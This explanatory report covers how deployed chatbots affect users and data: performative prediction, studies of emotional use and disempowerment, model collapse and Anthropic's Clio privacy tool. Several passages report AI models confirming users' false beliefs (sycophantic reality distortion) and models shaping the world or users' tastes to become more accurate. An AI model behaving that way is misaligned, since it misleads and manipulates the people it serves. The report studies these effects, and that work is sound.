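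| Version | Average in its training data | Days promised | Average after release | Error after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |

The promises tend towards 20 days, where promise and outcome agree, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

Every version fits its training data, so it passes its test before release. The error after release halves each time, so an engineer might think the model was adapting to some outside drift, but the wait for a refund has almost doubled. The loss function doesn't penalize long waits, so it wouldn't help to choose the model with the lowest performative risk, which also predicts a 20-day wait in this example.

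A model can lower its performative risk by making the world more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. If the coin's bias shifts toward the prediction, the model with the lowest performative risk makes more extreme predictions than the stable model, because extreme predictions push the coin further from 50–50 and make it easier to predict. A recommender system could similarly gain accuracy by narrowing its users' tastes.

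Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how sensitive the world is to the model. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. With squared error, γ and β are both 2 in the refund example, so the threshold is 1 and the office's 0.5 is below it. If each promised day added 1.2 days, successive versions would promise 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7 days, and the promises would keep growing without limit. Retraining can also make a model alternate between recommendations. Once the quiet 9.15 train has filled up, the next version of the chatbot stops recommending it, the train empties, and the following version recommends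 it again.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the theory to strong feedback. It shows that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge however strong the positive feedback is, as long as the outcome also has some component that the model doesn't influence. But the predictions can then settle far from the outcomes. In the refund example with 1.2 days of feedback, a penalty as heavy as the squared error would settle the promise at 12.5 days, while refunds took 25. Hardt acknowledges that the penalty preserves the ranking of alternatives but not the absolute numbers. That may be enough for a site that ranks videos, but a customer waiting for a refund needs to know the actual number of days.

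His method for measuring the feedback is more useful for monitoring. A company can take three successive versions and divide the second change by the first. In the refund example this gives (17.5 − 15) / (15 − 10) = 0.5, so after only two retrainings the railway could calculate a final value of 20 days. If the office also lost staff in the meantime, the ratio would reflect both the feedback and the staff losses.

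These results apply only partly to language models. The 2020 proof assumes a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which large neural networks don't have, although *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining has also reached stable points with neural networks. A more serious problem is the assumption that D(θ) is the same whenever a company deploys the same model. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for a year and forgotten the fare rules will not respond to it as a new user does. Companies also rarely learn what came of a chatbot's advice, so there is often no outcome from which to calculate a loss. For conversation, the theory gives reason to be wary of good accuracy figures, but it can't be used to forecast how people will change.

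### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analysed real traffic and ran a randomised trial.

For the traffic study, classifiers labelled more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. When one of these gave a positive result, narrower classifiers checked for particular cues, such as the model calling the user "honey". Most users in the sample treated ChatGPT neutrally or as a tool for tasks, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues.

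In a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers detected their target cue 3 to 10 times as often in spoken conversations as in written ones. People who want company may prefer to talk, so this doesn't show that voice makes people emotional.

The team also received 4,076 survey responses, 2,333 from a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode and 1,743 from its heaviest users. It linked the responses to each person's account so it could compare what people reported with how they used the product. The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. Respondents chose whether to take the survey, which appeared as a pop-up on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode had at first been available only on phones.

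OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. People entered this group after ranking among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on any one day. Some of them will have had an unusually talkative day, so the group's average use would probably fall afterwards whatever effect ChatGPT had on them.

The trial offers better evidence about cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

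Phang and colleagues reported that voice was associated with better well-being once they controlled for time spent. That adjustment is risky because participants decided how long to talk after they knew which version they had. If the engaging voice drew lonely people into longer sessions, people who spent equal time with different versions would differ in how lonely they were to begin with. In the revised abstract of the trial, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who used the chatbot more, by choice rather than assignment, were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026).

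The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, and without the extra precision that earlier measurements of the same people can bring, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a difference of 0.1, which would matter across hundreds of millions of users. All the conditions also involved ChatGPT, so the trial can't show what would have happened without a chatbot.

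### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind in 2026, looked for a different harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

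Suppose a man suspects that his sister is stealing from their mother. If Claude confirms the suspicion without evidence, it may distort his view of reality. If he asks Claude whether she is a bad person and adopts the answer, he has let Claude make a value judgement for him. If he then breaks off contact by sending her a message Claude wrote, he has also delegated an action. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript whether the sister is a thief or what the man values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They counted it as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as the user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

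| Form | Where the potential arises | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude could distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user delegates moral judgements | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user delegates value-laden decisions or actions | 0.018% |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe form of disempowerment potential, occurring in 0.076% of conversations. The team calculates that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. Users showed severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. The team treats vulnerability as a factor that could make harm more likely, not as disempowerment itself.

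The risk was concentrated in a few topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Reality distortion most often happened when the model agreed with what users already believed, and much less often when it made things up. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated.

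Claude Opus 4.5 gave the ratings on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that includes cases where it chose "severe" and the human chose "moderate", so the figures for severe cases are rough. The count of actual harm is probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

The definition also leaves out some changes that matter. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. By this standard, the ticket-office staff who forgot the fare rules were not disempowered, even though the railway couldn't quote a fare when the chatbot failed.

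To study change over time, the team analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. The increase was also too gradual for the release alone to explain it.

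The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose that of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 are worrying and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the users who complained no longer leave ratings, 50 of the remaining 500 conversations are worrying. The rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, but the number of worrying conversations is the same. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any single cause.

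For all three forms of disempowerment, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. They also did so where reality distortion had apparently happened. Ratings were well below average where a distorted action or value judgement had happened, often because the user had expressed regret. People can only mark down harm they notice, which is another reason for caution in training on their ratings. In a separate test, the team used a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written for the test. Its choices did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

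### Experiments on flattery and companionship

Experiments that vary the suspected cause give stronger evidence than Anthropic's correlations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, one of which followed a representative US sample for three weeks. Its title states the main effect of repeatedly discussing personal dilemmas with an AI system that readily agrees. When participants could choose, most picked the sycophantic system over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not for the quality of its advice. Three weeks is a short time in a friendship, and satisfaction is only part of a conversation's value. Still, these studies give better evidence of harm than the ChatGPT trial does, because they tested agreement itself rather than comparing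 voices and topics.

Companions can also help their users, at least for a while. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person, though the pairs of people had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. In a six-week study of students, those who received a companion designed for well-being did better than those who didn't.

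These findings don't rule out harm over a longer period. An AI companion may be better than being alone but worse than seeing a friend, so its effect depends on which it replaces. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This could be because the chatbot displaced friends, or because people who were losing their friends turned to the chatbot.

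### Why logs alone cannot show an effect

An effect is the difference between what happened to a person and what would have happened otherwise. A log contains at most the first half. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the gap has two parts:

gap = effect of heavy use on heavy users + gap that would have existed anyway

The same logs could result whether heavy use makes people lonelier or less lonely. Suppose heavy users score 50 on a loneliness scale and light users score 40. If the heavy users would have scored 48 with light use, heavy use made them lonelier by 2 points, and the remaining 8 points come from other differences between the groups. If they would have scored 55 with light use, heavy use reduced their loneliness by 5 points, even though they are still lonelier than the light users.

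Collecting more logs doesn't solve this, because people choose how much to use a chatbot and for what. Similarly, researchers at Oxford found that users' moods and Claude's behaviour vary together within a conversation, but this correlation doesn't establish which affects the other. A company also can't see what happens to people after they stop using its product. Someone who left because she had made new friends and someone too unwell to type both appear as inactive accounts.

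### Measuring effects on people

A company can supply the missing comparison by assigning a feature at random, for example by offering memory to a random half of its users. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including traits the company doesn't log. The company then compares everyone it offered memory, including those who never turned it on, with everyone it didn't. If it compared only the people who turned memory on, self-selection would again bias the comparison.

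An experiment needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, which is 400 people for a difference of 0.2 and 6,400 for 0.05. If only one in ten users offered a feature turns it on, the average effect is a tenth as large and the experiment needs a hundred times as many people. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a university survey usually has too few participants. A company running such an experiment still has to ask people about their lives, because its logs mostly record use of the product, which can grow as a person becomes more isolated. It also can't ethically assign people to a version it believes will harm them, but it can test a protective feature such as a reminder to take a break.

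Randomised experiments work badly when one person's use of a chatbot affects someone else, a problem called spillover. Suppose 100 applicants compete for 20 interviews, and a random half use a chatbot to write better letters. The assisted half wins 14 interviews and the others win 6. The experiment would appear to show a large benefit, but the assisted applicants took 4 interviews from the others, and the total didn't change. If everyone had the chatbot, the advantage would disappear. Spillover can also occur between friends, because a man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may leave a friend in the comparison group lonelier too.

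The usual remedy is to randomise whole towns, schools or companies, so that most people who affect each other are in the same group. This takes more participants than randomising individuals, because people in the same town resemble each other and each adds less information. The number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per town and ρ measures how alike they are. With 500 people per town and a ρ of only 0.02, the study needs about 11 times as many participants. It still misses effects that cross between towns, as many online effects do.

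Companies often release features in stages anyway, and a staggered release can serve as an experiment. Suppose a companion app reaches Denmark in March and Norway in June. Between February and May, average loneliness rises from 40 to 43 in Denmark and from 41 to 42 in Norway. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(43 − 40) − (42 − 41) = 2 points

This assumes that loneliness in Denmark would have risen by the same 1 point without the app. That is probably false if the company launched there first because demand was growing. After June, Norway has the app too, so it no longer shows what happens without it. If the effect builds up over several months, comparing later countries with ones that already have the app can give a badly wrong estimate. A company can avoid the first problem by choosing the launch order at random. If Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and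 Opus 4 to randomly chosen users a month apart, it would have had a much better chance of separating the models' effect from the other changes of that summer.

Unplanned changes can offer similar comparisons. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) studies how users respond when their AI companions are disrupted. It also describes earlier quasi-experimental work, which compares groups that were not randomly assigned. In that work, several forms of psychological distress became more common in what companion users wrote. Researchers can use such studies to observe distress that no ethics board would let them cause. But a public outage also brings news stories and angry forum posts, which may influence what people write.

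In a panel study, researchers survey the same people repeatedly and, with their consent, link the answers to their logs. The answers supply information the logs lack and show whether loneliness came before or after heavy use, though another event, such as a divorce, can still cause both. People also drop out of panels. Suppose a panel begins with 1,000 people, 400 are still answering after a year, and 30% of those 400 have become lonelier. The share of the original 1,000 who became lonelier could be anywhere from 12% to 72%, depending on what happened to the 600 who left. Researchers can narrow that range by comparing the earlier answers of those who left with those of people who stayed, and could also check the logs to see whether those who left had stopped using the chatbot.

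Interviews can find effects that nobody thought to ask about in a questionnaire. Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer because its earlier research had shown far more about what people used Claude for than about how Claude's outputs affected them. Researchers set the questions, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. Claude then conducts each interview and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. The tool sorts the answers into themes, and the researchers check its interpretation. Almost 81,000 people in 159 countries took part in one study.

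Interviews on this scale can reveal rare experiences, but they can't establish how common those experiences are, because the participants chose to take part. Participants also have to work out for themselves what the chatbot changed, which someone who still believes a delusion it encouraged can't do. Some may also hesitate to criticise Claude when Claude is the interviewer. Such interviews are probably most useful for finding outcomes worth measuring in a randomised study.

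### When a model's outputs become training data

Models also change their surroundings by adding to the data that later models learn from. People publish chatbot output in web pages, code and forum answers, and developers, including those at other companies, collect it to train new models.

Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2024 that training models on earlier models' outputs could lead to model collapse, in which each generation loses part of the original distribution. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguished early collapse, when rare content disappears, from late collapse, when outputs become narrow and no longer resemble the original data. For example, suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model that only copies frequencies learns from 10,000 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease (0.9999 to the power of 10,000).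 In that case the model will never write about it, and a successor trained only on its outputs can't recover it. Real models don't copy so literally, but they also learn less about what they rarely see.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers keep their old data. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), a position paper, explains that error grows without limit if each generation's outputs replace the previous data, but stays bounded if they accumulate alongside the original data, even though the share of real data keeps shrinking. For example, if every generation adds as much text as the original set contained, only 10% of the text is real after nine generations.

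Other researchers doubt that this settles the matter. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that well-behaved models avoid collapse when data accumulate, but that some models collapse severely even then. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still maintained that even a small synthetic share can induce collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible.

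Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. A model whose error stays steady has collapsed if the word means that extra data no longer helps, but not if it means endless decline. Even a lack of improvement would be a serious problem for a developer that spends heavily on each new model in the hope of making it better.

Hardt's 2026 paper clarifies how much fresh data is needed when there is no sampling error. If a share λ of the training data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, the distance between the model and the human distribution after t rounds is λᵗ times its starting value. With 90% synthetic data, 35% of the original gap remains after ten rounds, so even a small share of fresh text closes most of the gap. If developers also keep all the older synthetic data, the gap closes far more slowly. When 10% of each round's additions are human text,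 halving the gap eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about 1,000.

This analysis assumes unlimited data at every round, so it leaves out the accident that erased the rare disease. Even a model trained only on its own outputs never changes under Hardt's assumptions. His result is good evidence that a developer with a steady supply of human text can avoid runaway decline, but it doesn't show that rare knowledge will survive. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that newly collected real data can prevent collapse if it has enough weight in training. A developer can watch for losses by testing each new model separately on rare facts and minority languages, since an average score would barely change if the model lost them.

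The remedies also depend on a supply of human text that models haven't influenced. Hardt treats the human distribution as fixed. If people who talk to chatbots every day pick up their phrases and opinions, the fresh text that developers collect will carry some of that influence, and filtering out machine-written documents won't remove it.

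## How can a company study millions of conversations that no one reads?

Phang's and Sharma's teams had models label millions of conversations, but both teams knew beforehand what they were looking for. A company also wants to find uses and failures it hasn't thought of, without letting staff browse users' private conversations. The best-documented tool for this is Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described it in *Clio*.

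### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Ines, who lives in Ghent, misses a job interview at a brewery because a strike stopped her train. She can't drive because she has epilepsy. She tells Claude all this and asks for a letter to the railway demanding a refund. The first draft sounds furious, so she asks for a calmer one and thanks Claude.

The tool starts with a random sample. Analysts can sample conversations, which gives Ines's short exchange the same chance of selection as one with 200 messages, or they can sample Claude's replies and take the conversations that contain them, which favours long conversations. If 90 conversations have 2 replies each and 10 have 40, the long ones make up 10% of conversations but 69% of replies, so the choice affects every percentage calculated from the sample. Analysts can also have a small model screen the sample with a yes-or-no question. Anthropic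 did this before the 2024 US elections to find conversations about politics.

The next step is to extract facets, which are answers to questions about each conversation. A simple program can answer some of these questions, such as how many messages there were. Claude answers the others by reading the conversation. When asked for Ines's overall request, it might write, "The user's overall request is to write a polite letter asking a railway for a refund after a strike." Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other identifying details, so it leaves out Ines's name and Ghent. It should also leave out the epilepsy, but that depends entirely on its judgement.

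Another model turns this sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The list for a request for help complaining to an airline about a cancelled flight would be similar to the list for Ines's request, while the list for a request to fix a computer program would be very different.

An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k clusters, where the analysts choose k. It places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until little changes. Each round reduces the total squared distance between conversations and their centres:

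Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. Ines's letter might share a cluster with job applications and thank-you notes if k is small, but with other claims for travel refunds if k is large. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means works well even though conversations form a continuum. They keep their values of k secret because someone running many accounts could use those values to work out how much activity would escape notice.

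The tool discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model compares 50 summaries from inside it with 50 similar ones from outside. It then writes a two-sentence description of what sets the cluster apart and a short name, such as "Write refund claims to travel companies". Another model checks the description for private information. The analyst then sees the name, the description and the number of conversations, say 412.

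A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for groups of about 40 neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames each category to fit the clusters assigned to it. The number of clusters shrinks by a constant factor at each level, so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has about 100 in the middle.

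The top-level categories can be very broad. In Tamkin and colleagues' examples from WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot conversations, a question about metaphysics and a question about the load on a graphics processor were both placed in "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

### How well it worked in 2024

To test Clio on data with known answers, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages on 20 broad topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, it was 84% accurate. The team attributes part of the gap to Claude's tendency to avoid writing or discussing such material, and part to overlap between the categories.

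Each of these chats had one assigned topic, but real conversations often change topic. When staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The mistakes were mostly in long conversations on several topics, where the summary tended to include the more harmful requests and omit others. If Ines had also asked how to cheat on the brewery's aptitude test, the summary might have omitted her letter.

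Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the tool on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for a small model to read and summarise them. At that rate, 100 million conversations would cost about $49,000.

The team also compared Clio with Anthropic's existing safety classifiers on a sample of 500,000 conversations. For each cluster, they averaged Claude's scores for how concerning the conversations were and calculated the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of r = 0.71, so one accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

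That is modest validation, since both measures come from models, but the disagreements were useful. The classifiers had often flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons and harmless advice on résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Engineers could see these patterns without reading thousands of alarms.

Clio's most distinctive success was finding a spam network. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged them one by one had nothing to flag. Investigators looked at the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. Because Clio groups requests by meaning, spammers can't escape it just by changing the wording.

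To catch the network, staff had to connect the cluster to accounts, which the research version of the tool doesn't allow. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a separate safety version that can link results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff may see those results. This version has no minimum cluster sizes or final privacy check. Designated staff can also read conversations that it leads them to, so the promise that nobody reads the conversations covers research but not investigations of abuse.

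Neither version is good at finding very rare behaviour. If only one person asks for help with something terrible, the request won't form a cluster, so an analyst who finds no cluster on a subject can't conclude that nobody has raised it.

### Starting with the categories

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) sorted conversations into categories that the researchers had written in advance. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a tool called Privacy Filter first removed personal details, and then five classifiers based on language models assigned labels from fixed lists, the longest of which had 333 entries. OpenAI published only results that combined 100 users.

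Fixed labels are better than clusters for counting. A label means the same thing in March and September if the classifier stays the same, so a company can measure whether a use has grown. Two clustering runs on the same data produce different groups, so if the cluster of refund claims grows from 412 to 530, more strikes may have led to more claims, or the cluster's boundary may have moved.

Fixed labels also make it easier to link conversations with other data about the same people. A company could join each user's labels to their occupation in a sealed environment and release only totals for large groups. This could show whether nurses and teachers use a chatbot for different work, which is often impossible to tell from the conversations alone. But every added detail makes people easier to identify. Five lists of 20 labels each allow 3.2 million combinations, which means many users would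 have a combination that nobody else shares, even before their occupation is added. Annamalai and colleagues see this as a weakness of OpenAI's system, in which rare conversations could stand out by their labels.

The bigger drawback is that researchers can't write a label for something they haven't thought of. With a fixed list, they would probably have filed the spam network under marketing, along with thousands of honest shopkeepers. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic now recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for seeing what each category contains. A company can discover a new use through clusters, then write a label for it and count it from then on.

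### Outside researchers try the tool

In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude's users. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time external researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

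Each group wrote a set of facets and tested them on WildChat. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version, and Anthropic then ran it on conversations from April and May 2026. Its staff read every open-ended cluster description before passing the results to the researchers, who never saw those conversations.

| Group | Sample | Clusters that Anthropic redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
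|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards, and it told the researchers why. It also removed one facet from the figures for Oxford because it suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading descriptions.

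Under the agreements, the researchers chose their own questions and could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for accuracy, breaches of users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that might help people break its rules. It asked for some corrections to their description of the tool.

Still, Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs, helped phrase the questions, and had the final say over which data to share. It has published the aggregate results, so outsiders can check what the researchers concluded from the clusters, but not whether the clusters fit the conversations.

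The Stanford group found that in nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. In over half, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The "over half" result depends heavily on how Claude applied the definition. For example, Ines's letter affects the railway, and she can't unsend it. If Claude counted every such letter as consequential, the result would be much less surprising.

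In Oxford's preliminary results, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. But Claude rated both the user's mood and its own behaviour. If it found a conversation pleasant overall, it may have rated both sides as warmer than a human reader would, which would create some correlation by itself.

METR's analysis is also unfinished. It uses Claude to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then compares those estimates with how long the tasks took using different Claude models. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. But the correlation would be just as high if Claude doubled every estimate, which would make every speedup look twice as large as it was. The comparison between older and newer models would still hold,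 since the same error would affect both.

By August, when Anthropic announced the pilot, only the Stanford group had completed its write-up. The groups had about 60 days to analyse their results, after months of preparation and review. Anthropic found the process slow and resource-intensive, and hasn't yet decided how far it can expand the pilot. Its own teams can work faster because they avoid the privacy review required each time a draft dataset is shared with outsiders.

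### Why the output can mislead

A facet always produces an answer, even when the question doesn't suit the conversation. If a researcher asks, "What did Claude do wrong?", Claude might answer that it misjudged the tone of Ines's letter. This is true but trivial, since she got a better draft a minute later. K-means could then group her conversation with those of users whom Claude had badly upset. All 250,000 conversations in the sample would end up in clusters describing some fault.

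Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from questions like this. It recommends either including "nothing notable" or a similar option as a possible answer, or first using a separate classifier to select the conversations that have a problem.

The descriptions also tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation. The instructions for naming higher-level clusters state that names which clearly describe harmful behaviour "are slightly preferred". That makes sense for a safety team, which would rather look at ten false alarms than miss a real problem. Claude also tends to name an issue whenever it is asked to describe harms. Legal guidance can become "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user can become "uncritical sycophancy". The name then applies to every conversation in the cluster, so 3,000 conversations labelled as uncritical sycophancy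 may be ones in which Claude agreed with users who were mostly right.

Small changes in a question's wording can move conversations between categories, so Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They relied instead on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text of the conversations.

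But people use WildChat differently from Claude. Many WildChat conversations are requests for prompts to give to Midjourney, an image generator. It is easy to tell whether a user accepted the answer when they want one prompt and leave, but much harder when they paste in a contract, argue about two clauses and come back the next day with a new draft. Anthropic reports that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic.

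The 94% accuracy from 2024 applies to topics, so it offers little reassurance here. Tamkin and colleagues did not validate questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which make up much of what Oxford studied, so their paper gives no error rate for correcting those counts.

Clustering also simplifies conversations. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but the tool puts each conversation in a single cluster. It also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so one description may cover unrelated activities.

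Finally, the samples leave out much of Claude's use because they contain no conversations from Team, Enterprise or API customers. METR's sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The samples would miss a hospital that sends Claude 10,000 medical notes a day through the API, or a railway chatbot built on Claude. The pilot's percentages therefore describe consumers, and can't show how much of Claude's total work is consequential or how often businesses let it act unsupervised.

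### Four layers of privacy

The research version of the tool protects privacy in four ways. The model that summarises a conversation leaves out private information. The tool drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes a cluster also leaves out private information, and a final check removes any description that still contains it.

In a 2024 test, Tamkin and colleagues used a model to check text from different stages for private information. It found some in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. This is encouraging, but thousands of conversations produce only dozens or hundreds of clusters, too few to firmly rule out private information in 1% of cluster descriptions.

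Three of the four layers depend on a model's judgement of what is private. If each missed 10% of private details independently, only one detail in 1,000 would get past all three. If they all missed the same details, as many as one in ten could get through. For instance, all three might fail to flag an illness as private when nobody's name appears beside it. The fourth layer, a minimum cluster size, ensures that each cluster includes many people, but it can't stop one person's unusual detail from entering the cluster's description. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that such rich descriptions make a formal privacy guarantee difficult.

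For the pilot, Anthropic wrote a threat model, a document that sets out which attacks the system should withstand. It counts four outcomes as harm:

- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning something about a small, recognisable group
- exposing an organisation's private activities

For example, an old classmate who knows that Ines missed an interview should not be able to learn from the data that she has epilepsy. The document's hypothetical attacker is competent and motivated, and has all the published data, any other public information, and the most capable AI models.

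Totals can also reveal a category that the tool hides because it has too few users. For example, if a cluster of 100 conversations shows low frustration in 70% and medium in 29%, the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic counts this inference as a harm only if it leads to one of the four outcomes.

Anthropic then gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the threat model and the clusters it planned to publish. The lab had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. It identified none and found no violation of the threat model.

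It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, which Anthropic does not name, because the description had kept phrases distinctive of the tool. Anthropic doesn't consider this a violation, since the link didn't lead to a person or organisation. That seems fair for a popular project, but it would be more worrying for software that only 60 people use. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, make the descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and try the lab's method on its own future releases.

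The audit covered attackers who only read what Anthropic publishes. Annamalai and colleagues considered one who also plants conversations in the data. They built a local copy of Clio and filled it with WildChat conversations and invented medical chats. With Claude models, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom identified their illness in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the same facts. In a harder test with 100,000 chats, the attack extracted an illness in only 2% of cases, but every illness it extracted was correct. The final privacy check caught none of the 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness. This is good evidence that the layers can fail on the same cases.

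Anthropic thinks an attacker could plant conversations, but that it would be far too difficult to be worthwhile. It publishes the period a study draws from only after the study, and planted conversations would also have to be picked at random. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 50,000 to get 50 into the sample, and Ines's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances could learn of a study's design in advance, and that audits should assume stronger attackers than seem practical today.

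Anthropic's argument is persuasive for any one user in a study like the pilot. But it means that much of Ines's protection comes from the size of the traffic and the secrecy of the plans. The plans will be harder to keep secret as more researchers take part.

### A guarantee with a number

Differential privacy offers protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement or on what an attacker knows. Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into published results, with some randomness. Let x be the dataset with Ines's conversation and x′ the same dataset without it. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets in either order, and for every set E of possible results,

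Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

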